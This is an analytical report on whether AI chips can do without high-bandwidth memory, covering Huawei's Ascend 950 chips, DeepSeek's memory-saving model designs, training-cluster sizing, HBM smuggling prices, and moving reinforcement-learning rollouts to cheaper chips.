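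Huawei may need chips without HBM for some time, because its own HBM is not ready to replace foreign stacks. A paper on the programme for a chip conference in February 2027 describes a Huawei memory with five layers joined by hybrid bonding and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. 王 (2026) points out in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that nobody outside Huawei knows whether this design is related to the memory planned for the Ascend chips. The design's manufacturer and yield are also unknown. Meanwhile, unwire.hk relays reports that Huawei has told some customers to expect a considerable proportion of the 960DTs to contain HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

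## Models that need less memory

A developer who cannot get faster memory can change the model. In decode, the chip reads the weights and the KV cache for every new token, so making either smaller speeds up decode. Developers can store each number in fewer bits, store or read less of the cache, use only a few of the weights for each token, or move some of the data to cheaper memory. Most of the recent public detail about these methods comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights and technical reports. The quality figures in those reports come from DeepSeek's own tests.

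### Fewer bits per number

Rounding a finished model's weights to four bits reduces its accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the expert weights during the later stages of training, so that the model learns to work with less precise numbers. Current chips multiply a four-bit weight by an eight-bit number no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, so all of the gain is in memory.

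Cached numbers are harder to shrink, because a few of them are much larger than the rest and coarse rounding distorts the whole list. Google's method, from *TurboQuant* (2025), deals with this in two steps, which *PolyKV* (2026) summarises. It first applies a random rotation to each list, which spreads the outliers over all positions. The numbers then follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the text was, so one fixed set of eight levels suits them all, and three bits are enough to record the nearest level. The error has a known ceiling:

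error ≤ 2.72 ÷ 4^b

Here b is the number of bits used to store each number, and the error is the mean squared error as a share of the list's squared length. The error is at most about 4% at three bits and 17% at two.

No method that compresses each list separately can get the error below 1 ÷ 4^b, so even a perfect one would save only about 0.7 bits per number over TurboQuant at the same accuracy. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) also concludes that TurboQuant is close to the limit for this kind of compression. Larger savings have to come from similarities between tokens or between layers.

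Google says that TurboQuant cuts cache memory by a factor of up to six without loss of accuracy, according to The Korea Herald's *Google’s TurboQuant jolts memory stocks, but demand outlook seen intact*. Storing each number in three bits instead of 16 gives roughly that reduction. A service that already stores one byte per number, as in the worked example, would shrink its cache by a factor of only 2.7, from 12.3 gigabytes to 4.6.

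### Storing and reading less of the cache

DeepSeek V4 alternates two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one and uses a small index to rank the merged entries, so each new token reads only the top 1,024 (512 in the smaller version of the model). The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token reads all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged. At a context of a million tokens, the largest V4 model has a cache one-tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's. DeepSeek puts the V4 cache at about 2% of what a common layout needs (the layout in the worked example with two bytes per number).

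The company's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also shares the cache between layers. Only 4 of its 40 layers compute a long-range cache, and 34 others reuse it. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value, plus an index key of 128 numbers. With four bits per number and some scale factors, an entry takes 356 bytes. The model therefore stores 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. The worked example stores 122,880 bytes per token.

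The index could skip an entry the model needs. DeepSeek found no systematic loss in its tests but warns that such errors could appear in cases it did not test. On LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 before its final training stages and V4-Flash scored 44.7. But V4.1-Flash has about twice as many weights, so the similar scores do not rule out a loss from compression.

### Using few weights per token

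V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each token it generates. During prefill, when it processes the prompt, it uses only 8 billion per token, because most of the prompt passes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The model computes the cache for the other 20 layers from the output of the twentieth layer.

The saving in decode shrinks as more users share a batch. Each token goes to 6 of the 384 experts in a layer. If experts were chosen at random, four tokens would together use 6% of them, 64 tokens would use 63%, and 256 would use 98%.

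Using fewer weights also affects what the model knows. DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro, its 1.6-trillion-weight model, before either had gone through the final training stages. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 and V4-Pro 73.5. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of specific facts, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 and V4-Pro 55.2. DeepSeek attributes the smaller model's results to better training data as well as its design.

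### Moving data to cheaper memory

A chip can leave data in slower memory if it needs only a small, predictable part of the data at a time. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion extra parameters in lookup tables, with rows for sequences of two to four tokens. The rows the model needs depend only on the text, so the system can fetch them from the server's ordinary memory while the chip works on the first layer. For each token, the system fetches about 12 kilobytes from tables that take up 196 gigabytes.

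Operators can also move the caches of idle conversations to flash drives. DeepSeek keeps them there for at least 72 hours, so that returning users don't have to wait for the chip to reread the whole conversation. Over a link of 10 gigabytes a second, the 12.3-gigabyte cache would take 1.2 seconds to load. A cache of the same conversation at 890 bytes per token would take 9 milliseconds. To save more space, V4.1-Flash does not keep the unmerged recent entries on flash. If they are missing, the chip recomputes them from the last 128 tokens instead of the 5,120 needed for an exact result. DeepSeek reports that this causes a negligible loss of quality.

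These transfers save capacity and prefill work, but they do little for decode. The long-range cache of an active conversation has to stay in the chip's own fast memory, because the chip uses it for every token.

### The gap between slow and fast memory

The worked example has a model with 40 gigabytes of weights and four conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The table applies the savings to this example, assuming that the chip reads the whole stored cache at every step. The two bandwidths are those of Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT.

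| Change to the model | Cache per conversation | Steps a second at 1.6 TB/s | Steps a second at 4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 GB | 18 | 45 |
| Four-bit weights only | 12.3 GB | 23 | 58 |
| Three-bit cache | 4.6 GB | 27 | 69 |
| Cache as in DeepSeek V4 | 0.5 GB | 38 | 95 |
| Cache as in V4.1-Flash | 0.09 GB | 40 | 99 |
| Cache as in V4.1-Flash and four-bit weights | 0.09 GB | 79 | 196 |

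A V4-style cache brings the slow chip to 38 steps a second, close to the fast chip's 45 with the original model. With four-bit weights and the smallest cache, the slow chip runs well above 45. But each change speeds up the fast chip by the same proportion, so it stays two and a half times as fast.

Once the cache is small, nearly all of the memory traffic comes from reading the weights. An operator can reduce it by storing the weights in fewer bits, or by using each reading to produce several tokens. V4.1-Flash does the second with a small added module that drafts up to five tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass.

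The gap between the chips closes only if arithmetic becomes the limit. That could not happen with the original cache, because each extra conversation added too much reading. At 890 bytes per token, an extra conversation adds 80 billion operations but only 89 megabytes of reading. With about 950 conversations, nearly as many as the 950PR's 128 gigabytes can hold, a step would take about 78 milliseconds on the 950PR and 76 on the 950DT. Each user would get 13 tokens a second, which is tolerable for background work but slow for an agent that someone is waiting for. Real chips fall short of these peak figures, but the figures suggest that a sufficiently compact cache could remove most of HBM's advantage for large workloads that can tolerate delay.

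### Whether the savings weaken HBM controls

The same example shows how models that need less memory could weaken HBM as a chokepoint. A 950DT with 144 gigabytes of HBM can hold the weights plus either eight of the original caches or about 210 V4-style caches, one per conversation. With the V4-style caches, each conversation slows only from 29 tokens a second to 28. A country with a fixed number of HBM stacks could therefore serve about 25 times as many long conversations. The smaller caches also make slower memory adequate for more of the work, so a chip like the 950PR could do decode as well as prefill.

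Epoch AI points out that the same advances would ease Nvidia's constraints too. The methods are mostly public. Google published TurboQuant, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek designed those models to run on many kinds of hardware, and its software for mixture-of-experts layers ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as the baselines in tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips. A developer with plentiful HBM can adopt these methods and may have unpublished ones as well.

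Equal access can still bring unequal gains. Huawei's output is closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, so Huawei's relative position worsens as models need less bandwidth and performance depends more on arithmetic speed. This effect should grow, because Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte to widen.

The number of chips may have the opposite effect. If compact models let Huawei sell many more chips with ordinary memory, it could use some of the processor capacity that China's HBM shortage leaves idle. How much that narrows the gap depends on whether Nvidia also has processors idle for lack of memory, and on whether buyers accept slow decode. I expect the chip count to matter more than the shift towards arithmetic while HBM stays scarce in China, but nobody has measured either effect.

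Developers may also use the savings to build bigger models and support longer contexts, and so want as much HBM as before. DeepSeek's models are some evidence of this. V3.2 had 671 billion weights and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. If V3.2's weights take a byte each and V4-Pro's take half a byte, V4-Pro still needs about a fifth more memory for its weights. A million-token conversation in V4-Pro takes about as much cache as a 100,000-token conversation in V3.2, but DeepSeek now routinely supports million-token contexts, so the tenfold saving disappears when users fill them.

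V4.1-Flash kept more of its memory savings. Its main network is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash's, which adds about 134 gigabytes if both use half a byte per weight. But its cache is about 2,700 bytes smaller per token, so it needs less memory overall once a service holds about 50 million tokens of live conversation, or 500 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. A large service would easily pass that point.

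There are also plenty of uses for any leftover memory. In DeepSeek's tests, raising the model's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 on a scale of 100 improved its average score on eight hard benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model wrote about two and a half times as many tokens. Teams of agents working in parallel, each with its own context, also did better than single agents. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the best team result was 30% after eight hours, compared with 20% for a single agent.

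Investors briefly expected memory savings to reduce demand. When Google publicised TurboQuant in March 2026, SK Hynix's shares fell 6.2% in a day and Micron's fell 7%. Yoo Hoi-jun, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, told The Korea Herald that a smaller KV cache would not necessarily reduce HBM use, and an analyst at KB Securities expected cheaper AI to raise demand for memory. In July, a Samsung executive forecast that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, WDC, DRAM*. Samsung profits from that expectation, and demand for AI was growing for many other reasons, so the forecast is weak evidence that memory savings caused any of the demand. It does show that the savings had not ended the shortage by July.

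If a government wants to stay ahead of a rival, the memory savings change little as long as both sides adopt them. The main exception is when the rival has many processors idle for lack of memory, because it then gains more than a country whose processors already have enough.

Lower memory needs weaken HBM controls much more when the aim is absolute, such as keeping a country below some level of AI capability. A limit on HBM stacks that once achieved this will stop doing so as each stack supports more work, even if nobody smuggles anything. This is true even though developers use the memory they save. A developer who uses it for a larger model or a longer context is still short of HBM, but has a more capable system than the same stacks could run before.

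### What carries over to training

Pretraining benefits less than inference from these methods. It processes whole sequences at once, with no KV cache to reread for each token, so a compact cache does not help. Four-bit weights do not help much either, because DeepSeek starts rounding weights only after pretraining, and developers who train with rounding normally keep a more precise copy of each weight to update.

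The savings that carry over to training mostly reduce arithmetic or storage. Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token in training too, though the chips must still store every expert. Sparse attention, in which each token reads only selected entries, also works during pretraining. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, but used sparse attention for V4.1-Flash from the start. DeepSeek's main optimiser, Muon, stores one running average per weight, while the usual optimiser stores two. For the 40-billion-weight example model, that would cut the combined size of the optimiser's data and the precise weights from 480 gigabytes to 320.

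Reinforcement learning gains more, because generating rollouts is inference. Compact caches and token drafting speed up rollouts much as they speed up a public service. Offloading is less reliable. While V4.1-Flash generated rollouts, DeepSeek kept the lookup tables in GPU memory because the jobs were already at risk of running out of the servers' ordinary memory.

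## Whether a shortage of HBM still holds back frontier training

A frontier training run spreads one job over tens of thousands of chips, which exchange results every few seconds and have to wait for the slowest. People who think HBM still limits training argue that a chip with slow memory spends more time waiting for data and does less work per second, so the developer needs more chips. Adding chips increases network traffic, power use and the number of breakdowns, which leaves more of the hardware idle. On this view, a developer without HBM eventually reaches a point where adding chips gains almost nothing.

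Epoch AI points out that large clusters lose speed to communication. The rest of the argument depends on how much speed training loses to the slow memory.

### How many 950PRs would match a frontier cluster

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the best chip to test this on, because it probably doesn't use HBM and Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. Developers seldom disclose how many chips a run used, so the table covers three sizes of Nvidia cluster. An H100 does about twice as much eight-bit arithmetic per second as a 950PR, and the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 does five times as much. The last two columns assume that Huawei's cluster achieves two-thirds of Nvidia's utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. That fraction is a guess that allows for Huawei's less mature software and bigger network.

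| Cluster to match | 950PRs at equal utilisation | Share of 2026 output | 950PRs at two-thirds of the utilisation | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 40,000 | 5% | 59,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 H100s | 198,000 | 26% | 297,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 GB200 GPUs | 500,000 | 67% | 750,000 | 100% |

Huawei could supply a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s if one buyer got a quarter to two-fifths of the year's 950PRs. Matching 100,000 of the newer GPUs would take most or all of them, leaving few for prefill, which Huawei designed the chip for. Nvidia would need only about 1% of its 2026 output for the same cluster. A developer with fewer chips could also train for longer, since half the chips can do the same arithmetic in twice the time.

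Huawei would need just as many chips with HBM, because the 950DT, which has it, is no faster at arithmetic than the chips without it. Matching 100,000 H100s with 950DTs would still take about 198,000 of them, more than 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Matching 100,000 GB200 GPUs would take more 950DTs than Huawei can make that year.

The 950PR's memory is also well matched to its slow processor. The chip can do 1,250 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, the same number as the GB200's GPU, which has five times the arithmetic speed and five times the bandwidth. A cluster of 500,000 950PRs would have the same total memory bandwidth as 100,000 GB200 GPUs, 800,000 terabytes a second, and more than three times the memory capacity. If Huawei's Atlas 350 card is a better guide than the chip's announced specification, the Huawei cluster's bandwidth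 would be an eighth lower. Any training step that needs unusually many bytes per operation would slow down Nvidia's cluster about as much as Huawei's.

HBM reduces the number of chips needed only when memory bandwidth limits the work. Matching the total bandwidth of 100,000 H100s takes about 209,000 950PRs but only 84,000 950DTs. Memory bandwidth limits reinforcement learning rollouts, but it probably doesn't limit pretraining, which by the earlier estimate does about ten times as many operations per byte as a 950PR needs to stay busy.

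### What the extra chips cost

Using twice as many chips at half the speed doubles total network traffic, but each chip's link is no busier. Suppose 200,000 950PRs share a batch that 100,000 H100s would otherwise process, and each copy of the model takes up the same number of chips in both clusters. Each 950PR gets half as many tokens as an H100 would, spends about as long on them, and then exchanges just as many bytes of gradients. If the links are equally fast, the exchange takes up the same share of each step.

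Epoch AI puts the link speed of Huawei's 950 at about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, compared with 0.9 for Nvidia's GB200 generation. But Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can put data into a shared network, while all 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and 8 pods into a system of 8,192 chips, and traffic between distant chips shares parts of the network with traffic from many other chips. Huawei has not published how fast those paths are under load.

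Nvidia's network also slows down outside the rack, where each GPU's bandwidth drops from 900 gigabytes a second to 100. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs is split across nearly 1,400 racks, while 198,000 of Huawei's 950PRs would fill only about 25 systems if Huawei built its largest ones with them. How much this helps Huawei depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic inside each system. Epoch AI considers the evidence from production workloads insufficient to assume that Huawei's larger systems make up for its weaker chips.

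The failure rate rises in proportion to the number of chips. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one every 26 minutes, a cluster of 198,000 every 13 minutes and a cluster of 500,000 every 5 minutes. Since all the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole run until the software replaces the chip or goes back to a saved copy of the model. Optical links, which Huawei uses between racks, add to the problem. Epoch AI notes that the switches and optical modules in such large systems fail more often than a single rack of 72 chips.

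Power use would also rise. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If a 950PR drew the same, the chips in the Huawei cluster would need about 139 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

A cluster of 950DTs would face nearly the same problems, because the slow processor causes them. Epoch AI attributes the processor's low speed largely to manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes it, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next GPU fits about 224 million. The controls on chipmaking machines, which keep SMIC behind, therefore do more than the control on HBM to increase the size of the cluster a Chinese developer needs for training.

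### Models trained without HBM

Developers trained neural networks without HBM for years. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with HBM, the P100, came out in 2016, and its earlier ones used GDDR. In 2012, AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom, was trained on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of GDDR each. But it had only about 60 million weights, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

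Cerebras has trained much larger models without HBM. The wafer's SRAM cannot hold a large model's weights and optimiser data, so Cerebras keeps them in a separate memory server built from ordinary DRAM and flash. The server sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time, so the wafer has to keep only the activations from one layer to the next. The wafer computes the gradients and returns them to the server, which updates the weights.

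The link between them carries 150 gigabytes a second, less than a twentieth of an H100's memory bandwidth, but that can be enough. Sending the worked example's 40 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes about 0.53 seconds, during which the wafer can train on about 35,000 tokens at peak speed. If each wafer gets more tokens than that per step, and their activations still fit in the SRAM, it spends more time on arithmetic than on waiting for weights. Slow, cheap memory can then hold the model because each transfer of the weights is used for so many tokens.

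The models trained this way have been small by frontier standards. In 2023 Cerebras used 16 of its systems to train Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models with up to 13 billion weights. Training the largest took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 three years earlier. The first version of Jais, an Arabic model that Cerebras trained with the Emirati company G42 and others, had 13 billion weights, and a later version had 30 billion. In December 2024, Cerebras and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories demonstrated training on a model with a trillion weights using a single system.

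The Sandia demonstration shows that one memory server can hold a model of that size, but one wafer is far too slow to finish training it. At peak speed, a wafer would need about 120 years to do the arithmetic for training a trillion dense weights on 10 trillion tokens. Matching the 16-bit arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 6,300 wafers. Like Huawei's customers, Cerebras customers are limited by how much arithmetic capacity they can buy, but their limit comes from cost and production, not HBM controls.

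Cerebras's experience does not apply directly to the 950PR, because Cerebras's wafer reads activations from very fast SRAM, while a 950PR has to read them from its slower memory. No one has reported training a leading model on 950PRs. Training on the DF1000, the Chinese chip with DRAM bonded to its processor, could hardly have begun, since mass production was not due until late 2026. By its maker's figures, about 190,000 DF1000s would match the arithmetic throughput of 100,000 H100s, and each would have nearly twice the memory bandwidth of an H100.

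The absence of frontier runs on such chips is weak evidence that they cannot work. The 950PR went into mass production only in early 2026, and a training run takes months to prepare and finish. Developers who could attempt one also have better options. Chinese laboratories use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in China despite the controls. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that a security firm found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs on China Telecom's network. Nvidia disputed the finding's significance.

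### Training on Ascend chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the failure became public in August 2025. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers but still could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Commentators sometimes treat this as proof that China cannot train without foreign memory.

But the Ascend chips of that time had HBM. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and found an older generation of HBM in them. The 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, almost as fast as an H100, so slow memory probably didn't cause the failure.

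Software is a better candidate. Epoch AI describes CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, as far less mature and difficult to work with. Software can also change a chip's performance more than the choice of memory does. In one inference test that Epoch cites, the same Nvidia hardware generated 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one program and 9,228 with another. That difference is almost fivefold, while the bandwidth of Huawei's two 950 chips differs 2.5-fold.

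With the 950, Huawei added support for the programming style on which CUDA is based, which may help. Earlier Ascend chips used a style that is efficient but hard to write for and incompatible with programs made for Nvidia's GPUs. Both 950 chips have the same processor die, so the 950PR should benefit too. If DeepSeek's problem was mostly software, the 950PR may be easier to train on than the 910C, despite its slower memory.

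Successful runs on Ascend chips are no better as evidence about substitutes for HBM. In 2025, Huawei's researchers published Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. It shows that a skilled team, at least one inside Huawei, can finish a large run on Huawei's processors and network. But those chips also had HBM, so the run doesn't show whether other memory could replace it. The same goes for Chinese models trained on Nvidia GPUs, whether the GPUs were bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad.

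### What smugglers charge for HBM

The price Chinese buyers pay for smuggled HBM is indirect evidence about substitutes, since buyers with a good alternative would not pay much extra. The main figure comes from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published on 2 November 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of an HBM3E stack in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks, so the memory for one chip costs $24,000 to $32,000, according to a Russian summary, *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026).

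One smuggler described in the report runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, because US rules classify a package by its processor. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp, which raises the price of the rest. Brokers also sell HBM from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects.

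Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* and other articles retold one investigation's claims within days without confirming them. The Information said the full extent of the trade was unclear. Stan relays TechRadar's criticism that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that the practice is not new, citing a SemiAnalysis report from April 2025. By May 2026, South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations, more than in all of 2025, and about a third of that involved strategic goods such as chips. This is consistent with growing HBM smuggling, although the figure covers many goods.

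Much of the increase from several hundred dollars to $4,000 comes from the world shortage. 聯合新聞網's *高頻寬記憶體現貨價飆漲* reports a spot price of $2,100 for a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack in August 2026, four to five times the price under long-term contracts. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* gives a similar contract price of about $1.50 a gigabit, or $432 for such a stack. If the Shenzhen broker was talking about the same size, Chinese buyers pay roughly $1,900, or 90%, more than the spot price elsewhere. The percentage premium is larger if the broker meant a smaller stack, and smaller if the spot price has risen since August.

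Korean export statistics also show an overall rise in prices. 송 (2026), in *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다*, reports that the average export price in the category that includes HBM rose by about 87% between March and July, then fell by 3.6% in August. The category also covers other goods, such as equipment, so the trend is only a rough guide to HBM prices.

A premium of 90% still shows that some Chinese buyers value HBM far above its normal price, partly because they need it to finish chips designed for it. Huawei has asked some customers to find the HBM for its Ascend 960DT themselves. Without the last stack, a customer cannot use the processor, so that stack is worth almost as much as the whole chip. In that case, the high price reflects the design of the 960DT more than the needs of any particular stage of AI work.

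The price also doesn't show what buyers want the memory for. DeepSeek, for example, wants its 160,000 950DTs to run models. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, The Information asserts that training large models requires HBM joined to powerful processors, but the report's price evidence cannot separate demand for training from demand for inference.

Price is a reason to try the 950PR for pretraining. A 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory probably needs four 36-gigabyte stacks, which cost $16,000 at the Shenzhen price, while a whole 950PR costs about $12,000. It takes 198,000 950DTs to match 100,000 H100s. Smuggled memory for that many 950DTs would cost about $3.2 billion, and the same number of complete 950PRs would cost about $2.4 billion. A developer who used the 950PR for pretraining could also save its HBM for the work that needs it.

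Companies with legal access to HBM are economising as well. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports TrendForce's forecast that several chip designers will favour eight-layer stacks over twelve-layer ones in 2027, because supply is limited and not because demand is weak. The same number of memory dies can then serve 50% more chips. Shorter stacks hold less data but need not be slower, because height does not affect the number of connections to the processor. These designers are giving up capacity before bandwidth, which suggests that bandwidth is still worth its price to them, at least for chips that must also handle inference.

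High prices also reduce how much memory smugglers can buy for a given sum. Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the trade. Assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, it estimated that enough memory was smuggled for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. At the August spot price of about $58 a gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough for only about 21,000, though the distributors may have sold much of their memory earlier at lower prices.

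Epoch also considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide. This would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, or almost $300 billion at the Shenzhen price of about $111. Smuggling on that scale is very unlikely, but a single training cluster needs far less HBM. The memory for 198,000 950DTs comes to about 790,000 stacks, more than twice what Epoch's estimate implies for 2026.

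### Whether the limit is the memory or the amount of compute

The evidence suggests that HBM limits pretraining mainly through the total amount of compute a country has. When HBM is scarce, developers have to divide a small number of chips with fast memory among pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users. Chips like the 950PR ease the shortage by taking over work that needs less bandwidth, but they do not make processors plentiful or any faster.

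Huawei's total output for 2026 is only about 880,000 H100-equivalents, including about 379,000 from the 950PR. A cluster matching 100,000 GB200 GPUs would take 29% of that total, and the 950PRs alone could supply it. A cluster four times as large would take more than the whole year's output, whatever mixture of memory the chips used. If frontier runs grow faster than Chinese chip production, China will fall further behind in training for lack of compute, even if every 950PR can pretrain a model as efficiently as a chip with HBM.

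Much lower utilisation in a large cluster of 950PRs than in a similar cluster of 950DTs would support the alternative view that slow memory itself rules out frontier training. Zhang and colleagues found bursts of memory traffic in prefill, and pretraining includes the same kind of step, so there is reason to expect some loss of utilisation. If pretraining took 32% longer, as prefill did in their simulation with less than half the usual bandwidth, a developer would need about a third more chips to finish in the same time, which would be expensive but would not prevent the run.

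A developer could test this directly by pretraining the same model on a few thousand of each of Huawei's two 950 chips, with the same software and network, and comparing the time per step. A large gap would be evidence that training requires HBM, while a gap of a few per cent would leave the number of chips as the main constraint. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the conclusion rests on peak specifications, simulations of prefill and the smaller models trained on Cerebras wafers.

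## What inference without HBM gives to a frontier developer or a state

Even if frontier pretraining turns out to need HBM, a country can gain a lot by running models on chips that lack it. US controls on China have mostly aimed at training and treated inference as an ordinary commercial activity. But developers now use inference to improve their models, by generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, writing synthetic training data and running software agents that do research. A government can also gain power by running many copies of a finished model, including one that someone else trained.

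### Rollouts

The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating rollouts depends mostly on answer length. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, trained 32-billion-weight models with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and rollouts took 84% of the time for coding and 91% for mathematics. When they allowed 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on requests from a production service, where answers are shorter, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

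These are shares of clock time, which includes waiting. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the first GPU to finish its rollouts sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase, because the update could not start until the longest answer was complete. Generation therefore takes up a smaller share of the computation than of the clock time.

Training agents that use tools also takes time to set up test environments. In *RollArt*, a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on software engineering tasks. Generation took 54% of each step, updates took 23%, and setting up the test environments took 15%. Counting only GPU work, generation took about 70% of the time. For a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of weights, Alibaba used more than 3,000 GPUs and assigned five to generation for every one that did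 updates. Even then, the updating GPUs spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for rollouts.

A developer can generate rollouts and train on them using different chips because little has to pass between the two jobs except finished rollouts and new weights. When Gao and colleagues sent a 32-billion-weight model from one cluster to another, the first leg took about two minutes, but the generating chips kept working with the old weights during that time and lost less than 10 seconds. The generating chips don't need to exchange much data with each other either, so different groups of them can be different types of chip, as *RLBoost* (2025) points out.

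Chinese developers already use slower chips this way. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, kept the updates on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, and ran rollouts partly on two kinds of Chinese chip, a Huawei Ascend and Iluvatar CoreX's BI-V150. An hour on an H800 costs nine times as much as one on a BI-V150 but provides only about four times the memory bandwidth. A pool with only Chinese chips generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s raised the total speed and shortened the wait for the slowest attempts.

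All three chips have HBM, so this isn't a direct test of a substitute. But the BI-V150 reads its memory at only 800 gigabytes a second, and Li and colleagues joined these chips in pairs, giving each pair the same 1.6 terabytes a second as one Ascend 950PR. Rollouts can evidently run at that memory speed, at least for the 8-billion-weight model in that test. A frontier model would have to be spread over many more chips.

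A developer also can't give slow chips unlimited time to finish an attempt during training. The developer may update the model several times while a long attempt is running, and the new model then learns from the behaviour of an old one. Gao and colleagues found that accepting attempts from two versions back, instead of one, sped up early progress but slightly delayed the model in reaching its target score.

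DeepSeek runs rollouts and updates in turn on the same devices instead of splitting them between separate groups of chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, this means it does not have to decide how many chips each job gets. The arrangement suits a developer whose chips are all alike better than one that has a few chips with HBM and many without.

Agent tasks could suit chips without HBM better than mathematics does, because an agent that takes dozens of turns keeps reading new material, which is prefill work. Gao and colleagues compared Nvidia's H800 with its H20, which has more memory bandwidth but only 15% of the arithmetic speed. On equal budgets, the H20s finished mathematics rollouts in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The 950PR probably has more than three times the H20's arithmetic speed and 40% of its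 bandwidth, so it should do relatively well at the game and badly at the mathematics.

### How much HBM a developer could free

Suppose a developer has 100,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which have HBM, and uses 40,000 for pretraining and 60,000 for reinforcement learning. With Alibaba's ratio of five to one, 50,000 of those 60,000 generate rollouts and 10,000 do updates. If the developer moves some of the rollouts to 950PRs, the number of HBM chips it frees is

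chips freed = all chips × share used for reinforcement learning × share of that used for generation × part of generation moved

If all generation moves, the developer frees 100,000 × 0.6 × 5/6 × 1, or 50,000 chips, which hold 200,000 stacks of HBM at four stacks per chip. It could use these chips to more than double its pretraining.

The table shows how the result changes with the share of reinforcement learning that is generation. The 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, so the table assumes that two and a half 950PRs replace each 950DT.

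| Generation's share of reinforcement learning | 950DTs freed if all of it moves | 950PRs needed | 950DTs freed if half of it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| 70% | 42,000 | 105,000 | 21,000 |
| 83% | 50,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| 91% | 55,000 | 137,000 | 27,000 |

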